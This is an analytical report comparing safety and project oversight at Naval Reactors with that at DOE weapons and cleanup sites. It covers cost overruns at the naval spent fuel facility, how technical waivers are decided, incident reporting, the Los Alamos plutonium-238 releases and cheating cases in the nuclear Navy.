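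Naval Reactors approved the first baseline for the replacement in September 2018 and has revised it four times. The first four rows of the table come from GAO's *Naval Reactors* (2024), and the last comes from the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2027.

| Baseline | Approved | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | September 2018 | $1.69 billion | June 2025 |
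| First revision | October 2019 | $2.06 billion | June 2026 |
| Second revision | July 2021 | $2.33 billion | June 2026 |
| Third revision | October 2022 | $3.00 billion | September 2028 |
| Fourth revision | May 2025 | $4.53 billion | September 2031 |

In its December 2024 review, GAO put the cost increase at more than $2 billion, and the facility was officially about three years late. The overrun is now more than $2.8 billion and the delay is over six years. The fiscal 2014 budget request listed a cost of $1.45 billion and completion in 2022, so the project was already behind its early plans when it received its first baseline.

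The naval contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, explained each revision as it occurred. It attributed the first to a tight construction market, in which it struggled to attract subcontractors for the foundation and the steel. The second came after the pandemic and after excavation revealed unexpected geology.

The later revisions had more to do with poor work. In February 2022 an audit found that the concrete subcontractor had not carried out its quality program effectively. The foundation had cracked, and work stopped for about four months. Fluor also had to give part of the subcontractor's job to another company. Fluor later explained that the subcontractor had not fully understood the foundation's quality requirements.

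Fluor's audits had described slow corrections since April 2020. In September 2023 they still found that subcontractors missed deadlines for fixing problems, in some cases by two years, and that some problems recurred. By contrast, the Safety Board's specialists had praised the naval program for handling faults promptly.

Ordinary construction accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the overrun. In the Department of Energy's cost breakdown, the estimate for constructing the facility itself almost quadrupled between the original baseline and the current one, from $846 million to $3.36 billion. The estimate for design rose by about 10 percent, and the estimate for fuel-handling equipment rose by 34 percent. Naval Reactors predicted the cost of specialized nuclear equipment much more accurately than the cost of the building around it. However, some of the design work was already complete in 2018,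 which left less room for the design estimate to grow.

### What GAO found wrong with the estimates

GAO examined the third revision, then the latest, and found that it met only some of the standards for a credible cost estimate. The Defense Department's cost analysts had assessed the project independently in 2018, but nobody had updated their work for the later revisions. The contractor relied on outside subcontractors to cross-check the major costs. An independent estimator would probably have used different methods and had less reason to be optimistic.

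The estimate also assumed little risk of further cost growth. It relied on expert judgment instead of historical data, which GAO identified as a frequent cause of such optimism. It had no project-wide sensitivity analysis, a test of which assumptions affect the cost most. It also left out the facility's operating and maintenance costs, which Naval Reactors said it budgeted for elsewhere.

The schedule was more complete, but GAO questioned its credibility. The project's three levels of schedule did not always agree. One had the structural steel finished in August 2024 and another in February 2025. Nobody had calculated the likelihood of finishing on time, because Naval Reactors had set the completion date according to when the fleet needed the facility. The fleet's need was a good reason to want the facility by then, but it did not show that the contractor could deliver it on time.

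GAO's other main criticism was about independence. When a project is going to exceed its baseline, the Energy Department's order requires someone outside the project to analyze why. Naval Reactors is allowed to meet the order's goals in its own way, and its rules did not include this requirement. Naval Reactors relied on Fluor's explanations, which project managers had signed. The quality auditors also ultimately reported to project management.

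Naval Reactors officials told GAO that they practiced intrusive oversight of the contractors instead of using outside reviewers. NNSA agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations but considered two already complete, those calling for an independent analysis of the cost increases and an independent review of the quality program. GAO disagreed because people responsible for the project had carried out or signed the existing reviews. GAO still lists all six as open, although its status notes date from November 2024.

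The latest baseline is probably more realistic, since it gives the project an 80 percent chance of finishing within the approved cost. But Congress provided $424 million for fiscal 2026, about $100 million less than the Department of Energy had requested, and the department's current five-year plan does not fund the full baseline. The project would take up 29 percent of Naval Reactors' requested Energy Department budget for fiscal 2027. The department acknowledged that infrastructure spending over the past decade had forced Naval Reactors to cut back longer-term technology development.

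Naval Reactors may have learned from the spent fuel facility, whose original baseline set aside only about 7 percent for unexpected costs. Naval Reactors' next large building in Idaho, for examining spent fuel, has a preliminary estimate of $3.2 billion, and about a third of that is a reserve for unexpected costs.

### Demolishing naval reactors

Naval Reactors' demolition estimates, by contrast, seem to have been too high. The first large job in Idaho under its 2019 demolition agreement with Environmental Management was S1W, the prototype for the reactor on *Nautilus*. GAO reported in May 2026 that Environmental Management had demolished S1W and its associated facilities for about $117 million. Naval Reactors had estimated $870 million in 2025 dollars, more than seven times as much.

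Environmental Management expects to complete all the work planned under the agreement for about $1 billion, compared with a naval estimate of $5.8 billion. It plans to finish by 2035. Naval Reactors told GAO that it would have needed more than 100 years at its earlier rate of spending, partly because it had often moved demolition money to other infrastructure projects.

These figures exaggerate the difference in efficiency. The 2018 naval estimates were deliberately conservative upper limits for the department's financial statements. Naval Reactors officials told GAO that the estimates did not directly indicate what the office would have spent doing the work itself. Environmental Management's estimates for individual projects also leave out project management costs. Most of the expected savings depend on work Environmental Management has not finished, and planning documents show possible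 funding shortfalls of $64 million to $82 million a year from 2031 to 2035.

Still, there are good reasons to believe that Environmental Management is cheaper. It already had a demolition workforce at the Idaho laboratory, and it could add the naval buildings to an existing contract. It also has a national group of contractors compete for work, and can award follow-on jobs to those that perform well. Its more flexible radiation controls saved money too. Naval Reactors adopted a similar approach for its own demolition work in July 2019.

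Environmental Management is good at buying only some kinds of cleanup work. GAO has reported concerns that a lack of competition among its contractors made fair pricing difficult. Environmental Management probably has an advantage with naval prototypes, though, because it routinely demolishes nuclear buildings, while Naval Reactors mostly operates them.

### Overruns as a share of the original baseline

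Percentages allow a fairer comparison between projects of different sizes. At $4.533 billion, the naval spent fuel facility is $2.846 billion, or 169 percent, above its original baseline of $1.687 billion. The table compares this increase with those of the weapons projects in GAO's 2026 assessment.

| Project | Original baseline | Estimate as of June 2025 | Increase | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
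| Naval spent fuel facility | $1.69 billion | $4.53 billion | 169% | 75 months |
| Calciner, uranium-processing equipment at Y-12 | $0.11 billion | $0.21 billion | 97% | 51 months |
| Two main buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility | $5.91 billion | $9.70 billion | 64% | 73 months |
| The ten weapons projects over cost or schedule | $9.25 billion | $14.07 billion | 52% | Varies |
| All 16 weapons projects with baselines | $14.25 billion | $19.07 billion | 34% | Varies |

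The Calciner had the largest percentage overrun of the 16 weapons projects, but the naval overrun was considerably larger. The row for the ten projects over cost or schedule is probably a better guide to NNSA's performance than the row for all 16, because the other six were too new or already under revision. Even so, the ten projects' average overrun was less than a third of the naval figure.

Naval Reactors has only one major project with a baseline, which is too few to show that it is worse at construction in general. Baselines also exclude cost growth before officials approve them, and that growth has been severe at Savannah River and Y-12. The Hanford plant's cost has roughly quadrupled since 2000, a larger increase than the naval facility's, although the starting figure was an early estimate and not a comparable baseline.

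The evidence shows that Naval Reactors is not a better overseer in every respect. Its central technical control did not prevent an unrealistic estimate, a cracked foundation or years of slow corrections by subcontractors. Its confidence in its own staff may have contributed to these problems, because it saw less need for independent reviews that might have challenged the budget.

Strict technical standards can also make a project more expensive. The cracked concrete caused delay and extra work partly because the project enforced its quality requirements. Accepting the defects might have reduced the overrun but left a worse building. However, Naval Reactors knew its own requirements when it approved the budget, so the original estimate should have accounted for them.

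## Who may approve, refuse or waive technical work

The naval spent fuel facility ran late partly because the project enforced its quality requirements instead of accepting cracked concrete. Enforcing requirements this way depends on technical authority, the power to set or waive technical requirements and to approve or refuse departures from them. One director holds this power at Naval Reactors and exercises it through headquarters engineers, while contractors, field offices, program offices and separate safety offices each hold part of it at the weapons sites.

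### A request at a naval laboratory

In 2002 and 2003, NASA studied how the Navy manages submarine safety, hoping to improve its own human spaceflight program. NASA (2003) described step by step how Naval Reactors handles a technical request. A senior Naval Reactors official verified the description, so it is partly the program's own account.

Suppose engineers at Bettis want to use a valve that does not quite meet its specification. They write a recommendation, and the laboratory's experts in related disciplines review it. The engineers are not allowed to ask headquarters beforehand whether it will agree, because Naval Reactors wants the laboratory's independent judgment. If a colleague objects, the engineers must record the objection and explain why they did not follow it. They must also discuss any objection about reactor safety with the laboratory's general manager.

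At headquarters, the engineer responsible for that kind of component asks other specialists for comments, often questions the laboratory further, and then writes a reply approving the request, approving it with comments, or refusing it. Before sending it, the engineer needs the agreement of the other technical sections with a stake in the matter. Each reviewer considers whether the reply is sound in his or her own discipline and makes sense overall. If the engineer and reviewers cannot agree, their section heads try to settle the dispute. If that fails, the objectors write a dissent, and the director either decides or asks for more analysis.

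The director can also step in before a dispute arises. He receives a copy of every draft reply, traditionally on pink paper, and can hold it until its author has cleared it with him. Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director, traced this practice to July 1949 in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003), his testimony to a House committee after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Urgent equipment problems can follow a quicker route, but someone must still document them and obtain the same reviews.

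Naval Reactors' reactor safety section cannot veto decisions. It is one of about 25 sections whose heads report to the director, and it takes disputes to him as the others do. Its head does not manage a reactor system, and so has less reason to trade technical requirements against cost. Bowman said he did not want a separate safety department imposing oversight on everyone else, because he expected every engineer to be responsible for safety.

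Naval Reactors puts technical acceptability ahead of cost and schedule, at least in principle. Bowman told the committee that his staff first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then looked for one that fitted the budget and the timetable. Naval Reactors also tried to write requirements that its contractors could meet, which left less need for waivers. In NASA's shuttle program, requirements were often closer to goals. Engineers knew they could not meet some of them, and the program manager signed waivers for the exceptions.

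### A request at a weapons site

The Department of Energy's *Processing Exemptions to Nuclear Safety Rules and Approval of Alternative Methods* (2009), which the department reaffirmed in 2015, sets out how a contractor can request an exemption from a nuclear safety regulation. The contractor applies to the field office manager and must show that the exemption would be lawful, pose no undue risk to the public, workers or the environment, and be consistent with safe operation. It must also identify special circumstances, such as a conflict between two requirements or a cost that the gain in safety does not justify.

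The standard encourages contractors to talk to federal officials before they apply, to find out how likely an application is to succeed. This is the opposite of the naval rule. These talks probably save time on hopeless requests, but they also let contractors shape their technical case around what officials want to hear.

The field manager has 14 days to forward the request to the head of the program office. During that time the field office assesses only how soon the contractor needs an answer. It gives its opinion on the merits later. The head of the program office must decide within 180 days or explain the delay in writing. For an exemption from the main nuclear safety regulation, a second official, called a central technical authority, must agree. The department created that post after advice from the Safety Board.

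| | Naval sites | Active weapons sites | Cleanup sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| First federal recipient | Headquarters engineer responsible for the component | Field office manager | Field office manager |
| Deciding official | The same engineer, or the director if there is a dispute | NNSA deputy administrator for the program | Head of Environmental Management |
| Who else must agree | Other technical sections with a stake | NNSA's central technical authority | Another central technical authority |
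| Exemptions from radiation protection rules | Director | NNSA deputy administrator alone | The department's senior environment, health and safety official |
| Who can overrule a refusal | Director | Secretary of energy, on appeal | Secretary of energy, on appeal |

If an activity involves more than one program office, all of them must approve any exemption for it. That could happen at Los Alamos, where NNSA and Environmental Management each have a contractor.

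A refusal can also be expensive for the office that issues it. *Approvals And Rejections*, part of an earlier version of the standard, required the department, after a refusal, to make sure the contractor had enough money to comply or to order it to curtail or stop the work. An official who needs the warheads or the cleanup finished therefore has a reason to approve.

The director of Naval Reactors has a similar conflict, since he is responsible for both delivering reactors and keeping them safe. The weapons sites have a more independent check on paper, because a central technical authority can block an exemption that the head of the program wants. The formal right to refuse is therefore unlikely to explain Naval Reactors' better safety record.

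A larger difference may be which decisions reach someone who can refuse them. The naval procedure covers even minor changes to a technical manual. The Energy Department's exemption procedure covers only departures from federal regulations, and contractors and field offices decide many smaller matters themselves. One of these was the change of absorbent that led a waste drum from Los Alamos to burst in 2014. The contractors never reviewed the change properly, so no senior official was asked to approve it.

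Matthews and colleagues described another case, in which workers taking apart a weapon at a weapons facility found a crack in a high-explosive shell and stopped. Explosives experts called the crack trivial and recommended continuing under a procedure that nobody had reviewed. They apparently relied on their laboratory experience, and no one analyzed the hazard as the rules required. Under the naval procedure, the same experts would have needed specialists in other fields to agree, and the director would have seen a copy of the decision.

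### The director's eight-year term

Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982) protects the director of Naval Reactors, who makes the final decision on the naval side. The president must approve the appointment of the director, who may be a civilian or an active or retired naval officer. The secretaries of energy and the Navy must agree to end the director's term early, so neither can remove the director alone over a decision that raises costs or delays a ship.

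The director also has direct access to both secretaries, according to *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* (2000). He is a four-star admiral, and NASA described his term as the longest set by any law or order for a military post.

Most directors have served for many years. By October 2003 Bowman had served more than seven years and was only the third successor to Rickover. Admiral James Caldwell presented the office's budget in *Statement of Admiral James F. Caldwell* (2020) and was still director when he appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2023. Houston has since replaced him. But the term does not guarantee long service. Admiral John Richardson left in 2015, after less than three years, to become the Navy's senior officer.

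By contrast, most senior leaders at Energy Department headquarters served only about two years as of 2004, according to Matthews and colleagues. Seventeen people served as secretary of energy between 1977 and 2025, an average of less than three years each.

Long service gives officials more reason to be careful with waivers, since an official who expects to leave in two years may never see the consequences of approving a weak design. Bowman said that a junior engineer who helped design a component often became responsible for the same system years later, when it was in service. His section heads had worked in the program for an average of more than 25 years. They could remember why an earlier engineer had written a requirement, and NASA found that the program also encouraged staff to record their reasons in "Why?" documents.

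### Who is competent to judge a request

An official with the right to refuse a request may not know enough to judge it. In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 380 people at headquarters, about 300 of them engineers. A year later, Matthews and colleagues similarly estimated that about 80 percent of the headquarters staff were scientists and engineers. Even the director of public communications had technical training.

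Bowman argued that the government needed this expertise to be "a highly informed and demanding customer" of its contractors. Three senior officials and then the director interviewed each candidate. New engineers took an introductory course at headquarters and spent two weeks at a training reactor. They then studied nuclear engineering at a laboratory for six months and observed work at a shipyard for three weeks. They committed to five years, after which the program offered the best of them permanent jobs.

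Even so, 300 engineers could not recheck the work of 5,500 laboratory employees. NASA found that headquarters did not normally review all of a laboratory's calculations in depth. When headquarters wanted a thorough check, it could ask Knolls to review Bettis's work, or Bettis to review Knolls's. Separate companies ran the two laboratories then. Fluor now runs both, which may make their reviews of each other less independent.

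The naval figures are more than 20 years old, and the share of engineers may have changed. But the office still typically recruits military engineers who have completed its five-year program, so it is unlikely to have become mainly administrative.

Technical expertise was weaker at the weapons sites in 2004, when some managers of site and field offices had no technical background, according to Matthews and colleagues. More recently, GAO reported in May 2026 that the federal staff of Environmental Management, which oversees the cleanup sites, fell from 1,272 to 856 in two years. The table combines figures from that report with those GAO published in 2024.

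| Environmental Management's federal staff | End of fiscal 2023 | End of fiscal 2025 | Change | Vacancy rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General engineers | 251 | 174 | −31% | 51% |
| Nuclear engineers | 36 | 19 | −47% | 55% |
| Physical scientists | 163 | 117 | −28% | 30% |
| All staff | 1,272 | 856 | −33% | 45% |

The Office of Environmental Management now has 19 nuclear engineers for 15 cleanup sites, and eight of those engineers will be eligible to retire by 2030. Engineers and physical scientists make up about 36 percent of its staff, less than half the naval share in 2004. The comparison is rough because GAO's three categories leave out some technical jobs, and because the naval figure covers only headquarters while Environmental Management's includes its field offices.

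Most of the loss happened in fiscal 2025, when 409 people left, 312 of them through a government-wide program that paid employees to resign. Hanford lost 96 federal employees, a third of the office's staff there, according to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business (2026). Government Executive (2026) reported that the office planned to hire 174 people in fiscal 2026, which would still leave a third of its positions vacant. Many of the new hires will need at least a year of training.

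The department replied that the office still had the expertise it needed. It is also reassessing how many people the office needs, which could lower the vacancy rate even if the office hires no engineers. GAO calculated the 45 percent rate from the office's 2023 estimate of 1,515 positions, some of which may no longer be necessary. But officials told GAO in March 2026 that they did not plan to reduce the work to match the smaller staff.

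These departures cannot explain the leaks at Hanford or the drum that burst in 2014, because they came later. They are also weak evidence about NNSA, which has its own staff. But understaffing was already causing problems before 2025. GAO found in 2024, when the vacancy rate was 17 percent, that workforce problems at Environmental Management had contributed to delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents.

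More engineers would not have prevented every failure at the weapons sites. For years before Los Alamos paused plutonium work in 2013, federal officials knew the laboratory was short of criticality specialists, but someone with enough authority had to act on that knowledge. Bowman himself warned against crediting any single feature of the naval program, quoting Rickover's view that each part depended on the others.

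### The loss of USS *Thresher*

The submarine USS *Thresher* allows a comparison within one ship. It sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. A naval court of inquiry made 166 findings of fact and 19 recommendations.

The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) describes what the Navy thinks happened. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

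The submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, provided the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those joints were substandard. If the rest were no better, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

The Navy had built the reactor plant and the rest of the ship to different standards. The main difference, Matthews and colleagues emphasized, was that the Navy treated the reactor specifications as mandatory and the others as goals. If a reactor part fell short of its specification, the shipyard had to fix it or get permission to deviate, but a ship could go to sea with a weak joint elsewhere without anyone formally accepting the risk.

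This is better evidence than a comparison between Bettis and Hanford because the two standards applied to the same ship at the same time, but it covers only one ship. Strict reactor standards also could not prevent the loss of *Thresher*, because a failure outside the reactor plant disabled the reactor when the crew needed it most.

The Navy responded with a program called SUBSAFE, which covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it surface. SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. Program managers look after cost and schedule, technical experts set the requirements and approve exceptions, and a safety and quality office audits the work. A program manager who wants a waiver has to persuade an expert who does not work for the program.

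From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Better technology may explain some of the decline, but the decline is too large to dismiss.

Even SUBSAFE's mandatory requirements needed continued enforcement. In the mid-1980s, after several equipment failures, a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent and that they were beginning to see requirements as goals again. By then the Navy had created an independent safety office to strengthen compliance.

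SUBSAFE also shows that the Navy could get good results without a single powerful director. But in both SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors, someone with technical expertise has to agree before a project can relax a requirement to save time or money.

### What happens if the director is wrong

The director of Naval Reactors sets the requirements, settles disputes about them and is responsible for the work. The weakness of concentrating this authority in one person is that nobody in the program can overrule him if he makes a bad decision.

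The NASA team called Naval Reactors a "world-class" organization, but observed that, like the shuttle program and unlike SUBSAFE, it settled technical disputes within its own chain of command. The team pointed to SUBSAFE when it suggested how NASA could strengthen independent checks. Boehlert said in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA’s Organizational and Management Challenges* that the board that investigated the *Columbia* accident also wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority and a "truly independent safety organization."

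Bowman replied in his testimony that the program had other ways to catch a mistake. His staff presented both sides of a dispute to him in person, he gave a minority opinion the same weight as the consensus, and nobody had to fear reprisal for disagreeing. He relied on the safety section as a last check that his engineers were not growing used to warning signs. The laboratories could also object after headquarters gave them an instruction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed new reactor designs, but there are few other outside checks on the director.

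The program also trained people to disagree. Managers had to test a proposal critically even when everyone supported it. Knolls ran a three-hour seminar on the 1986 *Challenger* accident, in which NASA managers launched a shuttle despite engineers' objections. By May 2003, Knolls had held the seminar 143 times, for more than 5,000 people.

This largely addresses the risk that a director would not hear bad news. It does less about the risk that he would hear it and still decide wrongly, because none of these people can stop him. The system also depends on the director wanting to hear objections, and because he personally chooses every engineer at headquarters, he could end up with people who think as he does. Bowman was describing his own organization, and neither he nor NASA counted how often a dissent changed a decision.

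The long term has the same drawback. It protects a good director from political pressure, but a bad one could stay for eight years unless the secretaries of energy and the Navy both noticed the problem and agreed to act. The problem might be hard to notice because the Navy classifies most of the program's technical requirements.

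## How small faults are reported and corrected

Naval Reactors requires its contractors and ships to report faults that many organizations would fix without telling anyone, because its director can act only on problems he hears about. GAO examined this reporting system at the naval sites for its 1991 review, and NASA studied it in 2002 and 2003.

### How a naval incident report works

Almost any departure from normal operation at a prototype reactor, such as a blown fuse, a loose wire, an operator's error or a lapse in training, can lead to an incident report. In one case GAO reviewed, a worker entered a reactor space during routine maintenance without a pocket dosimeter, a pencil-sized tube that shows a radiation dose as it builds up. The main dosimeter the worker was wearing showed no exposure, but the site still issued an incident report because the worker had broken a procedure.

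Soon after someone notices a problem, managers gather the people involved for a meeting called a critique, according to NASA. The critique is meant to establish what happened, not to assign blame. For the most significant events, senior managers usually hold a second meeting to find the underlying causes and choose long-term remedies.

The head of the site or the captain of a ship reports the incident directly to the director and proposes a remedy. Headquarters engineers review the report, and other parts of the program receive it so they can prevent the same fault. At the laboratories, the contractor and Naval Reactors must agree on how to prevent a recurrence, and the report stays open until the contractor has finished the agreed work. NASA found that the program also checked afterward whether the remedy had worked.

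By 2003 the program sorted problems into three levels: incidents, near misses and minor deficiencies. Incidents, the most serious, always went to the director. Local managers formally reviewed near misses, and headquarters became involved in some of them. Sites also had to analyze and correct many problems too small to report to headquarters, and visiting examiners later checked how well the sites had done this.

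The remedies were often modest. One student at a prototype connected electrical power to the wrong source, and another removed the wrong fuses. Each time, the reactor shut down automatically and the student received more training. Retraining makes sense for a student, but it is also an easy way to close a report. If several students removed the wrong fuses, clearer labels might work better.

### The number of reports and audits

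The nine prototypes generated more than 12,000 incident reports between the early 1950s and July 1990. That is about 49 per reactor-year over 247 reactor-years, or nearly one a week for each reactor. The table gives rough annual rates for these reports and for other checks that GAO counted.

| Activity at the naval sites | Period | Number | Rough annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from nine prototypes | Early 1950s to July 1990 | Over 12,000 | 320 |
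| Field office audits of safety, health and environment | January 1988 to December 1990 | 919 | 306 |
| Headquarters audits at Bettis and Knolls | January 1988 to November 1990 | 28 | 10 |
| Radiological deficiencies at the Idaho site | One month in 1989 | 199 | 2,400, if the month was typical |

Formal incident reports covered only a small share of recorded faults. All the prototypes together averaged about 27 incident reports a month over their history, while the Idaho site alone listed 199 radiological deficiencies in one month. Virtually all the deficiencies were minor, and the site's records showed that it had corrected every one.

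GAO read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports: every report since the start of 1988, every report about certain safety systems, and every report since 1983 that Naval Reactors had marked as slightly more significant than the rest. This selection should have made serious incidents easier to find than a random sample would, but GAO described the incidents as typically insignificant.

Numerous reports of trivial faults are reassuring only if people also report serious ones. GAO found little when it checked exposure records and employees' allegations, which suggests that people did report serious faults. But the number of reports alone cannot show whether the naval sites were safer than the weapons sites, because a site that reports every blown fuse will have more reports than one that does not.

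Naval Reactors based its approach on a theory from industrial safety that accidents are the top of a pyramid with many minor faults at the bottom. Future ship captains heard one lecture about megacuries of radioactivity and another about picocuries, a unit a million trillion times smaller. The second was meant to teach them that small problems can quickly become unmanageable if nobody controls them.

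The theory that correcting small faults prevents large ones is most plausible when both have the same causes. An operator who skips a step without consequences may skip it again when doing so is more dangerous. The theory is weaker when the causes differ, as they do for falls and nuclear accidents. Naval Reactors applied it most thoroughly to reactor and radiation work, where shared causes are likely. Before the 1986 lapse at Kesselring, Knolls had managed asbestos less strictly than that work.

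### On-site inspectors and letters to the director

Naval Reactors uses its own staff, as well as contractors, to find faults. In 2003 it had about 70 people in each of its two laboratory field offices, or roughly one for every 40 laboratory employees. When field staff at Knolls recorded a deficiency, the responsible manager had a week to reply with a remedy. GAO found that the staff also watched two prototypes a week for three hours each, sometimes unannounced. Once a quarter, they monitored the prototypes for 36 hours straight.

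Headquarters also sent its own auditors. It expected the official responsible for a requirement to join the audit, rather than leaving it to an inspector with a checklist. The official could then see whether people at the site understood the requirement and could follow it.

NASA reported that the heads of the field offices and the contractors spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks and also wrote to him every two weeks. Many of the contractors' next most senior managers wrote to him every four weeks. Each writer had to discuss the subject of the letter with the headquarters staff responsible for that subject. A contractor would therefore have found it hard to hide a problem that the field office knew about.

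Each laboratory also had safety committees that were independent of the managers responsible for the work. The committees reviewed major technical and policy changes and could object to a proposal but not block it. If the managers did not accept an objection, the laboratory's general manager had to settle the dispute.

These arrangements did not always get faults corrected quickly, as the subcontractors' missed deadlines at the naval spent fuel facility showed.

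### Self-assessment at the weapons sites

Contractors at both the naval sites and the weapons sites carry out self-assessments, which are inspections of their own work. The government checks the results more closely at the naval sites. In the naval program, the field office prepared its own assessment of a site's performance, and headquarters auditors compared both assessments with their own findings. The auditors criticized a site if its self-assessment had missed a problem.

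In the early 2000s the Energy Department planned to rely more on contractors' self-assessments at the weapons sites and less on central inspections. Linton Brooks, then the head of NNSA, told the Safety Board that he had ended routine headquarters reviews the previous year. He wanted to give field office managers more responsibility because they knew the contractors' work firsthand, and said he would bring the reviews back if necessary.

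Matthews and colleagues saw some merit in this reasoning but pointed out that it depended on capable field offices and rigorous self-assessments. The department's director of independent oversight testified that some contractors' programs worked better than others, and that most were not yet rigorous or self-critical enough to justify less federal oversight. All the field office managers had said they had enough staff, but NNSA soon took steps to add people at Los Alamos and at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads.

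NNSA had therefore cut its headquarters reviews before most contractors were ready to replace them. It later restored a version of the reviews, in which its chief of defense nuclear safety assessed the field offices every two years.

Contractors at the weapons sites also had fewer kinds of events to report. They must file what the department calls an occurrence report when an event meets any of a list of criteria. LLNL's *Note regarding Document 4.3*, a notice about procedures at the Livermore weapons laboratory, described a cut in the list from 129 criteria to 69, which removed security incidents and financial losses. A shorter list may have helped people concentrate on safety, but federal officials would not automatically hear about a fault that met none of the criteria.

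### The plutonium-238 releases at Los Alamos

Reporting a fault does little good if nobody corrects it properly, as Los Alamos learned with plutonium-238, which gives off enough heat to power spacecraft.

In October 1994, cheesecloth that employees had used to clean a plutonium-238 glovebox caught fire in a can overnight. They discovered the fire the next day from a plastic bottle that had melted to the side of the can. The laboratory then inspected similar packages in a storage room and found one with corrosion seeping from under its lid. When employees opened it in a glovebox, the cheesecloth inside also ignited. Matthews and colleagues wrote that people took plutonium into their bodies in 1994, although later investigators counted both fires as near misses.

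Investigators warned that year that nobody had evaluated the hazard posed by the cans in Room 201B. In 1996, safety analysts concluded that if an employee dropped a package and it failed, the dose could exceed the legal limit. They also assumed that the packages would fail within a few years. Yet the laboratory set no limit on how much plutonium-238 the room could hold, did not regularly inspect the packages and had no schedule for processing their contents.

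On August 5, 2003, two employees were checking packages in the room against an inventory when a radiation alarm sounded. The investigators' report, posted online by the National Nuclear Security Administration (2014), traced the release to a package stored there since 1996. Its inner can and plastic bag had failed, and corrosion had sealed the outer can, so gas built up inside. Handling the package broke the seal and let contaminated gas escape. The employees received about 2 to 3 rem each, but the investigators thought the doses could have been far higher if the leak had faced one of them.

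The laboratory already had the knowledge to prevent this. Employees in the same building who worked with plutonium-239, the kind used in weapons, had changed their procedures in response to earlier packaging failures, but the plutonium-238 group had not. A few months before the accident, its staff found a package whose inner can had rusted through at the bottom. They took only limited action and did not document it.

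The department and the laboratory had also misunderstood the problem. In 1994 and 2000, the Safety Board made recommendations about storing nuclear material, but officials treated them as projects for dealing with old material when money became available. They did not see the packages as an immediate danger to the people who handled them.

Federal oversight did not make up for these mistakes. In their presentation on the findings, *Lessons Learned from Type B Accident Investigation of the August 5, 2003*, Lorence and Minnema called oversight by both the laboratory and the department "inadequate and ineffective." They advised federal inspectors to read past accident investigations before starting work at a facility.

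The same group at Los Alamos had a more serious accident earlier, in March 2000, when plutonium-238 escaped near a glovebox in another room. At least seven of the eight people present took some into their bodies, according to the Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation of the March 16, 2000, Plutonium-238 Multiple Intake* (2000). Three received doses well above the legal limit. The investigators of that accident also concluded that the laboratory had failed to learn from earlier events.

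Under the naval procedure, the reports from 1994 would have stayed open until Los Alamos had corrected the faults and someone had checked the result. Los Alamos did take corrective actions after the 1994 fires, but investigators later found most of them ineffective or inadequate. The naval procedure might have prevented the 2003 release, but only if officials had refused to accept those actions as sufficient and insisted on an effective remedy.

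Los Alamos has had plutonium-238 accidents since 2003. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) reported that someone took in the material in August 2018. The laboratory blamed a June 2020 exposure on a new type of glovebox glove, according to ExchangeMonitor's *LANL Fingers “New Type of Glove” in June Rad Leak* (2020). A glove failure is a different fault from the corroded cans of 2003, so the 2020 exposure does not show that the laboratory repeated its earlier mistake.

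### Current reporting rules

The current rules for the weapons sites come from the Department of Energy's order *DOE O 232.2A* (2017), which the department has since revised slightly. Department laboratories outside the weapons program, such as Berkeley Lab, follow it too. Employees may make a facility safe before they deal with the report.

Under the Department of Energy's occurrence reporting system, a contractor has two hours after discovering an event to decide whether it meets a reporting criterion. If the event is in one of the two more serious levels, "high" and "low," the contractor has two more hours to notify federal staff. For the least serious level, "informational," it has until the end of the next business day. *ORPS Training Module 1* (2018), the department's course on the system, lists these deadlines.

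The deadlines start only when someone recognizes the problem. In the course's example, an operator notices that the level in a tank has dropped and tells a supervisor, who realizes that the wrong tank is being drained. The two hours start when the supervisor realizes this, not when the operator notices the drop. A short deadline would therefore not have helped with the leak from Hanford's tank T-106 until someone understood what the falling readings meant.

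Managers can also report an event that meets none of the other criteria if they think it matters for safety. Los Alamos listed this criterion in its 2018 report on plutonium-238. The rules therefore let contractors report small faults as readily as the naval sites do, but leave much of the decision to their managers.

### Cheating and false records in the nuclear Navy

Strict reporting rules do not prevent people from falsifying records. In 2007, sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* skipped daily chemical checks of the reactor's cooling water for about a month and made false entries to hide it. The Navy discovered the falsification during a routine examination and removed the captain that October. It said neither the crew nor the public had ever been in danger.

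In December 2010 the Navy removed the captain of another submarine, USS *Memphis*, after an investigation found that sailors had cheated on training exams. The Navy also disciplined about a tenth of the crew.

A larger case involved the Navy's reactor training site near Charleston, South Carolina. Senior sailors there had shared answers to the exams they needed to pass to qualify as instructors. The Navy learned of this in early 2014, when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. At first the Navy suspected about 30 people. By that August it had implicated 78, was expelling at least 34, and had found that the cheating went back at least seven years.

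The Charleston case is the most troubling of the three for Naval Reactors because the cheating lasted so long at a site that trains its reactor operators. Frequent inspections did not expose it, and the program's heavy use of exams may have added to the temptation to cheat. Inspectors also relied on exam results as part of the evidence that operators were competent, so false results could mislead them. An inspection exposed the false records on *Hampton*, but at Charleston the Navy depended on a sailor willing to report his colleagues.

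## Contracts, fees and how closely the work is prescribed

A contractor has less reason to report its own faults if doing so could cost it money. This danger is smaller at the naval sites, where Naval Reactors pays Fluor a fixed fee, than at Los Alamos, where Triad's pay depends on NNSA's yearly rating.

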